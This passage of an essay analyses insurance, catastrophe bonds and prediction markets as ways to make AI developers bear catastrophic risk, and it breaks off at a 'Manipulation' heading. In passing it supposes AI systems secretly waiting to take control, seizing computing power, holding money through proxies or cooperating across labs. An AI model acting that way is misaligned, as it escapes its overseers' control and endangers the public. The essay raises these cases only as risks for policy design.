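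Most of the successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. A mutual's members keep the money that safety research saves, and they can put pressure on a careless member. An ordinary insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that can charge less because it didn't pay for the work.

### Could the developers pay $20 billion?

In his earlier papers, Trout argued for compulsory insurance mainly on the grounds that AI developers are judgment-proof. In his 2025 paper, he tested this claim by asking whether they could pay $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most coverage any company can get by combining policies.

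Using figures from mid-2025, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between. Neither was likely to have the cash, so their victims would have depended on investors being willing to put in more money.

Both companies have grown much larger since. Fortune reported Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 results in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026), and The Next Web reported OpenAI's in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026).

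| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in Trout's test | About $2 billion a year | $3.7 billion in 2024 |
| Time to take in $20 billion at that rate | 10 years | More than 5 years |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Time to take in $20 billion at that rate | About 3.5 months | 6 months |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $567 million | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |

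Neither company has spare income, so each would still have to borrow or sell shares to pay a $20 billion judgment. They could probably do so after an ordinary accident, but might not be able to after one that made investors doubt the whole industry. Anthropic has also promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with the victims for its remaining assets. The large technology companies are still safe by this test, although The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that Alphabet and Meta are spending more cash than they bring in.

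An AI could destroy more than the $20 billion that insurers will cover, so passing the test is little evidence that insurance would work for catastrophes. If the company in the earlier example had to buy $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets, at a fair price that fell with the risk, its $200 million precaution would save it $60 million a year instead of $50 million, which would still be too little for the company to take it.

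Trout says he was surprised to reach a similar conclusion. Twenty billion dollars is small compared with what most key developers already have, so commercial insurance can't add much to the damages they could pay. He now thinks the better argument for insurance is that developers have reasons besides limited assets to take too little care.

The race between AI developers discourages them from working to prevent catastrophes. Work on a disaster that may never happen doesn't win customers the way a more reliable chatbot does, and a company that falls behind may lose its investors. Competitors can also copy safety research. If a project costs $100 million and would save each of five developers $30 million, none of them will pay for it alone. An insurer that covered all five would save $150 million in claims, so it would fund the project. The developers also share a reputation, as nuclear operators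 did when the public turned against all of them, careful or not, after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Trout also asks his readers whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. He expects them to answer no. This is only an appeal to intuition, but if correct, it also counts against Hanson's and Weil's punitive damages, which work by putting more of a company's money at risk. An insurer's power to refuse cover would then matter more than its prices, because a founder who doesn't mind losing $80 billion would still have to meet the insurer's conditions if the law forbade training a model without a policy.

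### How much cover, and from whom

The effect of the requirement therefore depends heavily on its details. Trout describes a bad version in which many developers and users of AI must carry about $100 million of cover against all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete for this business, wait for claims before working out what to charge, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest companies would use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent and have no more reason than the parent to slow AI development.

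His preferred version would apply to only a few frontier developers. Each would need at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from a highly rated insurer that wasn't its own captive. The policy would have to cover biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, which ordinary policies exclude.

Nobody sells such a policy. Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, so a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. He expects no offers much beyond $500 million. He would encourage the developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if the developers didn't.

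A mutual could draw on the industry's own engineers, and Trout argues that no single member could control its board. But the members would all face the same competitive pressure and might agree on undemanding rules. Their potential losses might not deter them, because if five equal members shared a $2 billion loss, each would pay $400 million, a little over 2% of what Anthropic took in during one quarter.

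The liability rule affects the insurer's behaviour too. Under negligence, courts often judge a company by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered every developer could keep its claims down by keeping the industry's standards low. Strict liability removes this incentive, which is one reason Trout prefers it.

Insurance does nothing where the law doesn't hold developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* to a group advising California. The group's draft had suggested that encouraging insurance might make companies pay for the harm they cause. If a statute shields developers from lawsuits, or victims rarely win, the insurer has few claims to pay and little reason to care how safe its customer is.

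### Weil's proposal

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, July 2026) describes how compulsory insurance could work. The government would decide how much cover a developer needed in different circumstances and check that insurers were solvent and behaved properly. Insurers, not the government, would judge the AI systems, using their own specialists or outside evaluators, and would write their safety rules into the policy. Weil prefers this to private certifiers chosen and paid by the developers, because an insurer that is too lenient has to pay for the accidents.

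Under the plan, officials don't have to know what proper care looks like, which is what appeals to Hanson about liability. They would still have to choose the minimum coverage, with the same risk of an accidental ban as under Hanson's requirement. Weil accepts some of this. He thinks the system is working if a company has to slow down because it can't afford the premium for what it wants to do.

#### Missing loss data

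Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes. Weil replies that an insurer doesn't need to know the exact probability, only a price at which it is willing to take the risk. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had any record of launch failures. For AI, they could look at the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer had released the model. They would charge more where they were unsure, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to examine.

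Trout adds in a Lawfare article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), that an AI is much cheaper to test for failures than a nuclear reactor. He also writes that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government study estimated once in every 20,000.

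That is a good reason to trust insurers over officials on accidents that happen often enough to be counted. It is a weaker reason to trust them to price the risk of a runaway AI, which might behave well in every test. Insurers also couldn't properly assess the most advanced models, partly because companies such as Anthropic had restricted access to them, according to CSIS's account of a June 2026 analysis by the broker Gallagher Re.

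#### Models that change every few months

Weil's answer on pace is more convincing. Business liability policies normally last a year and cover everything a company does, so a developer wouldn't need a new policy for each model. Insurers already adjust premiums when a customer's business changes. For workers' compensation, for example, they base the premium on estimated payroll and correct it at the end of the year. An AI insurer would reassess a developer that began a major training run, let the public download a model it had previously kept on its own servers, or found that a model was more capable than the insurer had assumed. Smaller updates would fall under the existing policy.

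#### Disasters larger than the policy

Weil concedes that the premium will not reflect tail risks, which are extreme but very unlikely disasters. The insurer can't pay for them either, so it has no more at stake in them than a paid auditor. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of human extinction is an expected loss to the world of $80 billion a year. It would add $2,000 a year to a fair premium on a $2 billion policy, and the insurer would never pay out because no one would be left to make a claim.

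He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and keep some government oversight of the largest risks. The liability would help only if somebody discovered the false assessment before the disaster. For harms above the insurable limit, he suggests making all developers share the cost or having the government cover part of it. He still wants punitive damages for near misses.

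Weil also replies that the same precautions often prevent both ordinary harm and catastrophe. An insurer worried about ordinary break-ins would want a developer to protect its models from theft, contain them during tests and monitor its agents, which would also make a catastrophe less likely. He cites the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's safeguards and containment failed in ways that could also lead to something much worse. His argument is plausible for security, but less so for research on whether an AI is secretly waiting for a chance to take control, which might prevent no insurable losses. Chen and Hua found that liability fails to encourage this kind of research.

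### What insurers sell now

Insurers cover some AI risks, but in small amounts. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay if an AI tool performs worse than an agreed target. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026. Armilla AI covers errors and made-up answers for up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private certification of AI, funded the CSIS report that lists these products. The report's figures come mostly from the insurance industry and the press.

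The specialists do some of what Weil has in mind. AIUC insures only AI agents that meet its own safety standard, and has outsiders test them every three months. Munich Re examined an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance. But Armilla is an agent for other insurers, including two from the Lloyd's market in London, and those insurers pay the claims. Weil's argument requires that whoever judges the risk loses money when they get it wrong. When an agent judges badly, the insurers behind it bear the first loss, though they may then stop backing the agent.

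These products are meant for businesses that sell or use AI tools, and the developers of the largest models need much more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million, which is 1.5% of the sum in Trout's test. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case and used its own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

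Insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks partly because so many businesses use the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies of $1 million each, and each customer has a 1% chance of a total loss in any year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million every year and can plan for it. If every customer relies on one model and they all fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs $10 billion in reserve.

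### Exclusions

Many insurers are removing AI from businesses' existing general policies. More than 60 insurance groups applied to do so in 2026, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W.R. Berkley. AIG obtained permission but said it had no plans to use it.

Most of them used standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy language for American insurers. Its three forms, available since January 2026, let insurers exclude claims involving generative AI. The main form applies to commercial general liability, the basic policy that covers a business for injuring people or damaging their property. In July the company confirmed that it was working on further exclusions for AI agents.

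W.R. Berkley's own, broader wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because somebody suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, wants a more careful approach.

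By August 2026 there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026). But most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). Courts will have to decide what those policies cover. They tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous, but not always. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against claims that its social networks were addictive.

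CSIS worries that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, because many businesses won't do what they can't insure. Exclusions change coverage of catastrophic risk less than they seem to, because, as Trout points out, ordinary policies almost certainly already excluded warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and capped payouts per claim. Exclusions could encourage safety if uninsured customers demanded more care from developers, but customers have little bargaining power. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for copyright and similar claims. Such terms don't bind third parties injured by the AI.

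### The lesson of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, is the best test of insurers as regulators of software, and the results are discouraging. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University studied it in 2025. According to CSIS's summary of their findings, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of insisting on better security, and they set shallow requirements and enforced them unevenly. They also paid customers' ransoms, which may have financed more attacks.

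Some insurers made things worse by supplying lawyers who, after a break-in, stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written account of what went wrong could be used as evidence of negligence. This made the customer harder to sue but no safer. Trout admits that this happens and calls it the worst way for regulation by insurance to fail. He proposes a duty to disclose incidents, together with strict liability, under which there is less to gain from hiding carelessness. He notes that injuries at work fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after American states had made employers liable for them regardless of fault. Insurers' inspectors probably contributed to the fall, but workplaces also changed in many other ways over those years.

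Trout defends cyber insurers mainly by arguing that they priced the risk well overall. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, yet that year they paid out only 32.4% of what they collected in premiums. This shows that the business was profitable but doesn't show that it made anyone safer. Trout himself treats a figure below 40% as a sign that insurers charged too much, and he acknowledges that they stayed profitable partly by excluding the worst disasters.

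He also argues that crude premiums are better than none. If an insurer charges by the size of a developer's business and ignores its precautions, the developer still has a reason to grow more slowly. Such a premium works like a tax on model size, and like that tax it doesn't reward precautions.

Cyber insurers have improved recently. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of using a yearly questionnaire, and they generally agree on a few basic requirements, such as two-step login. It isn't clear how much of this will carry over to AI. According to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company wants to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks, says that standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents.

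Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic about supply. They argued in May 2026 that fears of AI being uninsurable are overdone, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a separate market will develop, as it did for cyber insurance. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature, helped by many moderate losses from which insurers learned what to charge.

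A very large loss could lead insurers to stop covering AI developers. Trout finds that insurers price rare disasters fairly well when they know they are covering them, but badly when the disasters surprise them. They had not priced the risk of terrorism on the scale of the September 2001 attacks, which cost them $32.5 billion. Many then limited their cover or stopped selling it, which held up large construction projects until the government stepped in. If insurers withdrew from AI in the same way, developers required by law to carry cover would have to stop work until someone sold it again.

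## Catastrophe bonds for AI disasters

Insurers pass on some of the disaster risk they can't afford to hold by selling catastrophe bonds, typically for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors earn high interest but lose their principal if a defined disaster happens. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers sell these bonds too. Daniel Reti runs Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risks, so he would probably gain from such a market.

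### From sale to payout

In December 2025 the insurer Beazley sold $300 million of catastrophe bonds to protect itself against a cyber disaster hitting many of its customers at once. The trade site Artemis lists the terms in its deal directory under *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)*.

Beazley issues the bonds through a Bermuda company called PoleStar Re, which is a special purpose vehicle. Investors pay their money to the vehicle, which holds it as collateral. Beazley pays the vehicle a yearly premium, which goes to the investors along with the collateral's earnings. In an earlier cyber bond from the insurer AXIS, the collateral went into a fund of US Treasury securities and investors received 9.75% a year above the fund's return, according to Insurance Journal (2023). If no disaster costs Beazley enough to trigger a payout by the end of 2028, its investors get their money back. If one does,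 the vehicle pays some or all of the money to Beazley.

The bonds come in three classes:

| Class | Amount sold | Losses from one event that it helps to cover | Expected yearly loss | Yearly premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.82% | 7% |
| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.31% | 9% |
| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.05% | 10.5% |

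If one attack cost Beazley $700 million, the class C investors would lose all $60 million. Class B covers a quarter of the losses between $600 million and $1 billion, so its investors would lose $25 million. Class A investors would lose nothing. Beazley pays $25.1 million a year for this protection, nearly seven times the $3.7 million a year that investors can expect to lose.

Catastrophe bonds are attractive for an AI developer that might be judgment-proof because the money is already in the vehicle and can't be lost in a bankruptcy. But every dollar of cover ties up a dollar of capital, whereas an insurer can promise much more than it holds because its customers rarely all make claims together.

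### The coupon and the safety index

In Reti and Weil's version, a frontier developer would take Beazley's place, and the collateral would cover harm caused by the developer's AI. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, with a base rate plus a surcharge that is higher for less safe developers. An independent body would rate each developer's safety on a Catastrophic Risk Index, similar to a credit rating, using audits and safety tests like those that METR and Apollo Research already run. Regulators could also refuse a licence to any developer without a minimum amount of cover.

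The surcharge is essential because the developer doesn't have to repay investors after a disaster. With a fixed coupon, the bond would therefore weaken the developer's reason to be careful, as ordinary insurance can.

To estimate the coupon, Reti and Weil suppose that investors expect to lose 2% of their money each year. They multiply this by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6, because the odds are so uncertain, and add the result to the original 2%:

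2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

They think a large developer might pay about $10 million a year. Five developers would then pay $50 million a year, enough for about $350 million of cover if the yearly cost is 14% of the cover, or $500 million if it is 10%. They call this a floor and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The price looks plausible compared with Beazley's class C bonds, which have almost the same expected loss and pay 10.5%. But Beazley's earlier cyber bonds were more expensive, paying 10.5 to 11.3 times the expected loss in 2024, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. At those multiples, an AI bond with a 2% expected loss would pay 21% to 22.6%, and $50 million a year would support only $221 million to $238 million of bonds. The comparison is rough, since multiples tend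 to be higher for bonds with smaller expected losses. Still, investors know less about AI catastrophes than they knew about cyber losses in 2024, so the first AI bonds could easily cost more than Reti and Weil expect.

### Half a billion dollars against a pandemic

Split equally, $500 million would give each developer $100 million of cover. Insurers told Trout they might sell a single developer more than that, at a lower price. A developer could buy both, but the total would still be small. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI helped someone start a pandemic that did as much damage, $500 million would cover 1/32,000 of the loss, or about $1.50 per American. A $5 billion market would cover 1/3,200.

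The developers could afford more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $10 million roughly every 80 minutes. Finding investors may be harder, at least for an unfamiliar risk. Sales of catastrophe bonds in general are heading for a record, according to Evans (2026), *144A catastrophe bond issuance set to break annual issuance record in 2026*. But the main market in cyber bonds, those that large investors can resell to each other, was worth only $1.235 billion at the end of 2025. For *Catalysing Cyber Risk Transfer to Capital Markets*, written for the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, Pain (2024) interviewed people who buy and sell these bonds. Nearly all expected steady growth and no sudden boom.

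Reti and Weil care at least as much about preventing disasters as about paying for them, but the coupon is too small to give a company much incentive to take precautions. The company in the earlier example could halve its risk for $200 million a year. With $100 million of cover, its coupon is at most $14 million. Even in a $5 billion market, its share would cost $100 million to $140 million a year. If halving the risk halved the coupon, the company would save $50 million to $70 million, plus the $50 million reduction in its own expected loss. That is still less than the precaution costs, so the company would decline it.

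A developer whose coupon fell from 14% to 10% on $100 million of bonds would save $4 million a year, which could make cheaper precautions, such as some extra testing, worth taking. The index might also influence customers and regulators, though a public index could do that without any bonds.

### Choosing a trigger

A catastrophe bond needs an exact definition of the disaster that costs investors their money. Reti and Weil consider basing that definition on court awards, measured events or losses across the industry.

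A court award is the most accurate trigger, because a judge or jury has already decided who was responsible and for how much, but it is slow. The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended 24 years after the accident, while Beazley's bonds last three years. Victims would have to wait for the courts, and the vehicle would have to hold investors' money long after the bond was due to end.

If the bond paid out on a measured event, such as an AI gaining access on its own to more than a set amount of resources, the money could arrive much sooner. But the measurement may not match the harm people suffer. Jamaica received nothing from its catastrophe bond when Hurricane Beryl struck in July 2024, because the storm didn't meet the bond's conditions. Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond* (2024) quotes a World Bank official who pointed out that a bond costs more if it pays out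 more often.

Bonds covering computer failures can also leave large losses uncovered. The reinsurer Hannover Re has a bond that pays if a major American cloud provider's service is down for long enough. That same July, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The firm that does the calculations for the bond estimated insurers' losses at between $540 million and $1.08 billion, Artemis reported, but the firm's head thought the bond was unlikely to be affected. An AI could likewise do enormous damage without holding the resources that would trigger its bond.

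A bond with an industry-wide trigger pays out when total AI losses across all companies pass a set amount. Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible, but careful developers share the cost of a careless one's failure. Swiss Re sold a $50 million cyber bond of this type in 2023. It could rely on firms that estimate the insurance industry's losses from each large event. Such estimates would work less well for an AI bond because they count insured losses. Many insurers are now excluding AI from their policies, so a disaster could cost the public billions and add little to the total.

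Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers. A measured event might move the money into escrow, and a court ruling might then release it. This would stop investors from getting their money back while a case was under way, but victims would wait as long as they would if a court award were the only trigger.

### Whether a developer could influence its own trigger

An AI developer can affect whether a catastrophe bond pays out, whereas Jamaica can't make a hurricane stronger. The developer decides how to train its AI, how closely to watch it and when to shut it down, and it keeps most of the records of what happened. Once an accident is under way, the developer may want the bond to pay. Suppose the bond pays out once an AI has seized $100 million worth of computing power, and it has seized $90 million worth. If the bond would cover the developer's damages, the developer gains by waiting. Using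 a court award as the trigger has a similar weakness, because a developer with $100 million of cover has little reason to fight a $100 million claim. Investors could ask for control of the legal defence, as liability insurers often do, and for independent monitoring. Hannover Re's investors get a live view of the cloud regions their bond covers, according to Insurance Business' *Parametrix issues second cat bond to cover aggregated cloud-outage events*.

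A developer could also conceal an accident to protect its score on the index. It knows more about its next model than investors do, so it might buy extra cover just before releasing a model it had doubts about.

One reader of Reti and Weil's article thought it treated the definitions too briefly. It is unclear, for example, whether an AI holds the money in a fund it controls through a person who does what it wants, or how the definitions apply when AIs from several laboratories cooperate. A developer that wrote the bond's terms could settle these questions in its own favour.

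Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, would let developers write their own triggers. They address misbehaviour by present-day AI and leave aside the debate about extinction. They expect investors to demand a higher return if a trigger is too narrow or vague. For narrow triggers this seems backwards, because investors lose money only when the trigger is met. A trigger that misses most disasters makes the bond safer for them, so they should accept a lower return. Victims need a broad trigger but have no part in the sale, so a regulator would have to set the definition on their behalf.

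### Selling a risk that moves with the stock market

Investors like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the rest of their portfolios. Reti and Weil concede that an AI disaster, by contrast, would probably cause AI shares to fall just as the bondholders lost their principal. They suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares while collecting the coupon.

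That protection could cost more than the coupon pays. Suppose an investor holds $100 million of AI bonds and expects technology shares to halve after a disaster. To cover the loss of all $100 million, the investor has to bet against $200 million of shares. If the shares rise by 10% in a year without a disaster, the bet loses $20 million, while the coupon pays $10 million to $14 million. A smaller bet would be affordable but would leave most of the loss uncovered.

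AI bonds can't be sold as an uncorrelated risk, but investors may still buy them if the return is high enough. Cyber bonds have the same problem. Pain found that investors were cautious because one incident could hit many companies and lower the prices of many assets, but they still bought the bonds. AI bonds may even help diversify a fund that mostly holds hurricane bonds, because hurricanes and AI disasters are unlikely to happen together. The fund's clients would benefit less, because they probably also own technology shares, which could fall in the same disaster.

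### What unsold bonds would reveal

Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale of AI bonds would be informative, because a lack of buyers at plausible prices would suggest that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

A high yield on an AI bond might only mean that nobody knows how great the danger is. Economists call this ambiguity, as opposed to risk, where the odds are known. An investor who would accept a known 2% chance of loss for a 6% return might refuse an AI bond at 14% because the true chance could be 0.2% or 20%, even without believing it is 20%.

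Cyber bonds show how much unfamiliarity can affect a price. Beazley's multiples fell from between 10.5 and 11.3 in 2024 to between 5.1 and 8.5 in late 2025. The 2025 average for property bonds, which mostly cover natural disasters, was 2.97. If that were the normal reward for risk, and the rest of a cyber bond's price reflected errors in the models, then a bond with a modelled loss of 1% a year would have had an implied true loss of 3.5% to 3.8% at the 2024 prices and 1.7% to 2.9% at the later ones. Cyber risk is unlikely to have fallen that much in about a year. AM Best attributes the lower multiples to the novelty wearing off and to insurers telling investors more about their business.

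Bonds can also be scarce when investors are willing to buy them. No resellable cyber bonds came to market in the first eight months of 2026. Brittany Baker of CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, said in Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026) that investors wanted more bonds than were available, and that insurers were getting cheap protection elsewhere. In November, Beazley returned to the market seeking at least $200 million.

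Regulators would learn more from a successful sale. Investors who accept a 14% coupon presumably expect to lose less than 14% a year, which puts a rough upper limit on their estimate of the risk. But that limit covers only disasters that meet the bond's trigger, and it leaves out extinction, since no investor would survive to bear the loss.

No AI developer appears to have sold a catastrophe bond by early December 2026. In September, Baker still spoke of AI as a future source of business. Investors already take on the risk of some disasters that people cause on purpose. By June 2026, the insurer AXA XL had secured $67.5 million of protection from the first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States (Evans 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond is the first ever to cover US terrorism risk*).

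Cyber bonds may already cover some harm from AI, since an attack by an AI agent can produce the same insurance claims as one by a person. But they pay only after very large losses. Beazley's bonds begin to pay at $500 million, while analysts estimated that the CrowdStrike failure would cost the company $80 million to $120 million, Artemis reported. In July 2026 the investment manager Man Group said that these high thresholds should protect bondholders from the turbulence that models skilled at hacking, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, might cause, according to Artemis' *Reinsurance linked investment* (2026). The thresholds also mean that an AI-assisted attack could do hundreds of millions of dollars of damage without the bonds paying anything.

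## Prediction markets and decision markets on AI risk

Prediction markets are meant to estimate how likely an event is by having people trade contracts that pay out if it happens. Catastrophe bonds also give a rough estimate of risk, but as a by-product of raising money. Robin Hanson has promoted prediction markets since the 1990s. He also proposes that governments use them to choose policies, which could include choosing between liability and licensing for AI.

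### From price to probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI accident kills at least 1,000 Americans by the end of 2030, and otherwise pays nothing. If it trades at 3 cents, the implied probability is about 3%. Someone who believes the chance is 5% can pay 3 cents for a contract they value at 5 cents, and their buying pushes the price up. Someone who believes the chance is 1% will sell, which pushes the price down.

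The exchange issues two contracts for every $1 it collects, one that pays $1 if the accident happens and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the exchange doesn't have to take a side.

Prediction markets have a good record on ordinary questions. The 2007 version of Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, a paper first written in 2000, cites studies in which betting markets beat national polls on US presidential elections 451 times out of 596 and Hewlett-Packard's official printer sales forecasts six times out of eight. Prices also tend to be well calibrated, according to *Collective intelligence in science* (2026), meaning that events priced at 10 cents happen about 10% of the time.

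Forecasting platforms can build a similar record on AI questions that resolve soon, such as when a model will reach a certain test score. That record would be weak evidence of how well they forecast catastrophes. Telling a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk by counting outcomes takes thousands of comparable questions. Hanson also notes that betting markets with high trading costs tend to misprice long shots.

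### Comparing two laws

A decision market is a prediction market on what will happen if a particular policy is adopted. Suppose Congress is about to pass either a licensing law or a strict liability law for AI. An exchange offers a contract that pays $1 for every 1,000 people AI kills over the next ten years, up to $1,000. It runs a separate market in this contract for each law. When Congress passes one law, the exchange cancels all trades in the other law's market and refunds the traders.

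| What happens | Result for someone who paid $12 in the licensing market |
|---|---|
| Congress passes strict liability | Gets the $12 back |
| Congress passes licensing and AI kills 5,000 people | Receives $5 and loses $7 |
| Congress passes licensing and AI kills 20,000 people | Receives $20 and gains $8 |

This trader's profit does not depend on what happens under strict liability, so the trader has to consider only futures with licensing. A price of $12 is therefore a forecast of 12,000 deaths if Congress passes licensing. If the contract trades at $9 in the strict liability market, strict liability appears to save 3,000 lives compared with licensing.

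Both forecasts are averages. A price of $12 could reflect near certainty of about 12,000 deaths, or a 1.2% chance of a million deaths and otherwise none. The $1,000 limit also makes the price understate the risk of disasters that kill more than a million people. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, but it would add only 10 cents to the price, the equivalent of 100 deaths.

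### Voting on values, betting on beliefs

Congress would probably ban AI if it looked only at deaths, so it needs a measure that also counts the benefits. Under Hanson's system, "futarchy", elected representatives would define that measure of national welfare, perhaps starting with GDP and adding life expectancy, leisure and the environment. A proposal would become law whenever a market clearly estimated that it would raise welfare.

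Under his sample rules, anyone could make a proposal for a $100,000 fee, refunded ten times over if the proposal passed. A proposal would pass only if the difference in price stayed at least twice the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers for two weeks. A second market could veto the proposal if traders expected it to lower welfare as politicians would define it a year later. This would give politicians a chance to fix mistakes in the definition.

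For AI, politicians would decide how much economic growth a prevented death is worth, and traders would estimate which law would do better by that standard. People who disagree about foom could accept the same procedure and bet against each other.

### Correlation and cause

The two prices can mislead even if no trader makes a mistake. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that they reflect what tends to accompany a decision, which may differ from what the decision causes. If the chair of Tesla's board fired Elon Musk, traders might take it as a sign that she hated him and would damage the company in other ways. Tesla's share price in the market conditional on his firing could then be low even if replacing him would help the company.

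Congress might similarly choose licensing mainly when the news about AI was bad. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out safer or more dangerous, and Congress learns which before it votes but traders don't:

| | Deaths under licensing | Deaths under strict liability | Chance that Congress picks licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is safer | 3,000 | 6,000 | 25% |
| AI is more dangerous | 15,000 | 18,000 | 75% |

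Licensing saves 3,000 more lives than strict liability whether or not AI is dangerous. But if Congress picks licensing, there is a 75% chance that AI is dangerous, so traders expect 12,000 deaths (75% of 15,000 plus 25% of 3,000). If Congress picks strict liability, they expect 9,000. These forecasts give the same prices as before, $12 and $9, so choosing the law with the lower price would mean choosing the worse law.

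In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that this can happen, but only when the people deciding learn something after traders have set the price. He would let insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know, and announce the decision time just before deciding. If the decision might be put off, waiting becomes a third option with its own market.

Dynomight doubts that letting the market make the decision helps. In one example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The coin whose contract has the higher price is flipped and pays $1 for heads, and the exchange cancels trades on the other. Coin A is the better choice. But if the truth about coin B might come out before trading ends, paying 90 cents for its contract is nearly safe. The buyer collects $1 if coin B always lands heads, and gets a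 refund if it always lands tails, because its price collapses and coin A is flipped instead.

When Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, they bid coin B far above coin A. Hanson replies that the prices were correct by the time the market closed, because the experiment revealed coin B's nature a day earlier. Dynomight's example is still a good reason to ignore prices from well before a decision.

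Hanson's solution seems workable for a company board that can set a date and act on it. It is harder to apply to Congress, which negotiates for months and gets classified briefings. Letting officials trade on those briefings would create problems of its own.

Another solution is to leave part of the decision to chance. A theorem by Chen and colleagues, described in *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), shows that a decision market rewards honest forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the prices. Congress could give the law with the worse forecast a 1% chance of being chosen. If the forecasts were right, this would cause 30 extra deaths on average, and few politicians would want to defend the lottery. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids the lottery by having experts forecast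 something that can be observed whichever option is chosen. For AI, this might be the result of a safety test conducted under either law, though the result would have to predict later deaths well.

### Long waits and thin markets

A trader who corrects a long-term forecast has to wait years for the reward. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster within ten years costs 5 cents, but the true chance is 2%. The opposite contract costs 95 cents and has a 98% chance of paying $1, for an average profit of 3 cents over the decade. At 4% interest, the same 95 cents would earn about 46 cents in a bank, so a sensible trader would leave the price uncorrected.

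Paying interest on traders' money largely solves the problem of long waits for payouts. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports an experiment in which long-term markets without interest had the largest pricing errors, while those with interest were about as accurate as short-term ones. The long wait also reduced accuracy less than earlier theory had predicted. Hanson's version is to settle bets in index fund shares, so that traders earn the market return while they wait.

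A market with few traders can also produce erratic prices. Hanson points to laboratory markets that worked well with four people trading $4 over four minutes. He adds that a market with power over important policies would not stay small, because interested parties would put money into it. That is probably true of a vote on AI licensing, but those parties would not necessarily know much about AI catastrophes.

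### Manipulation

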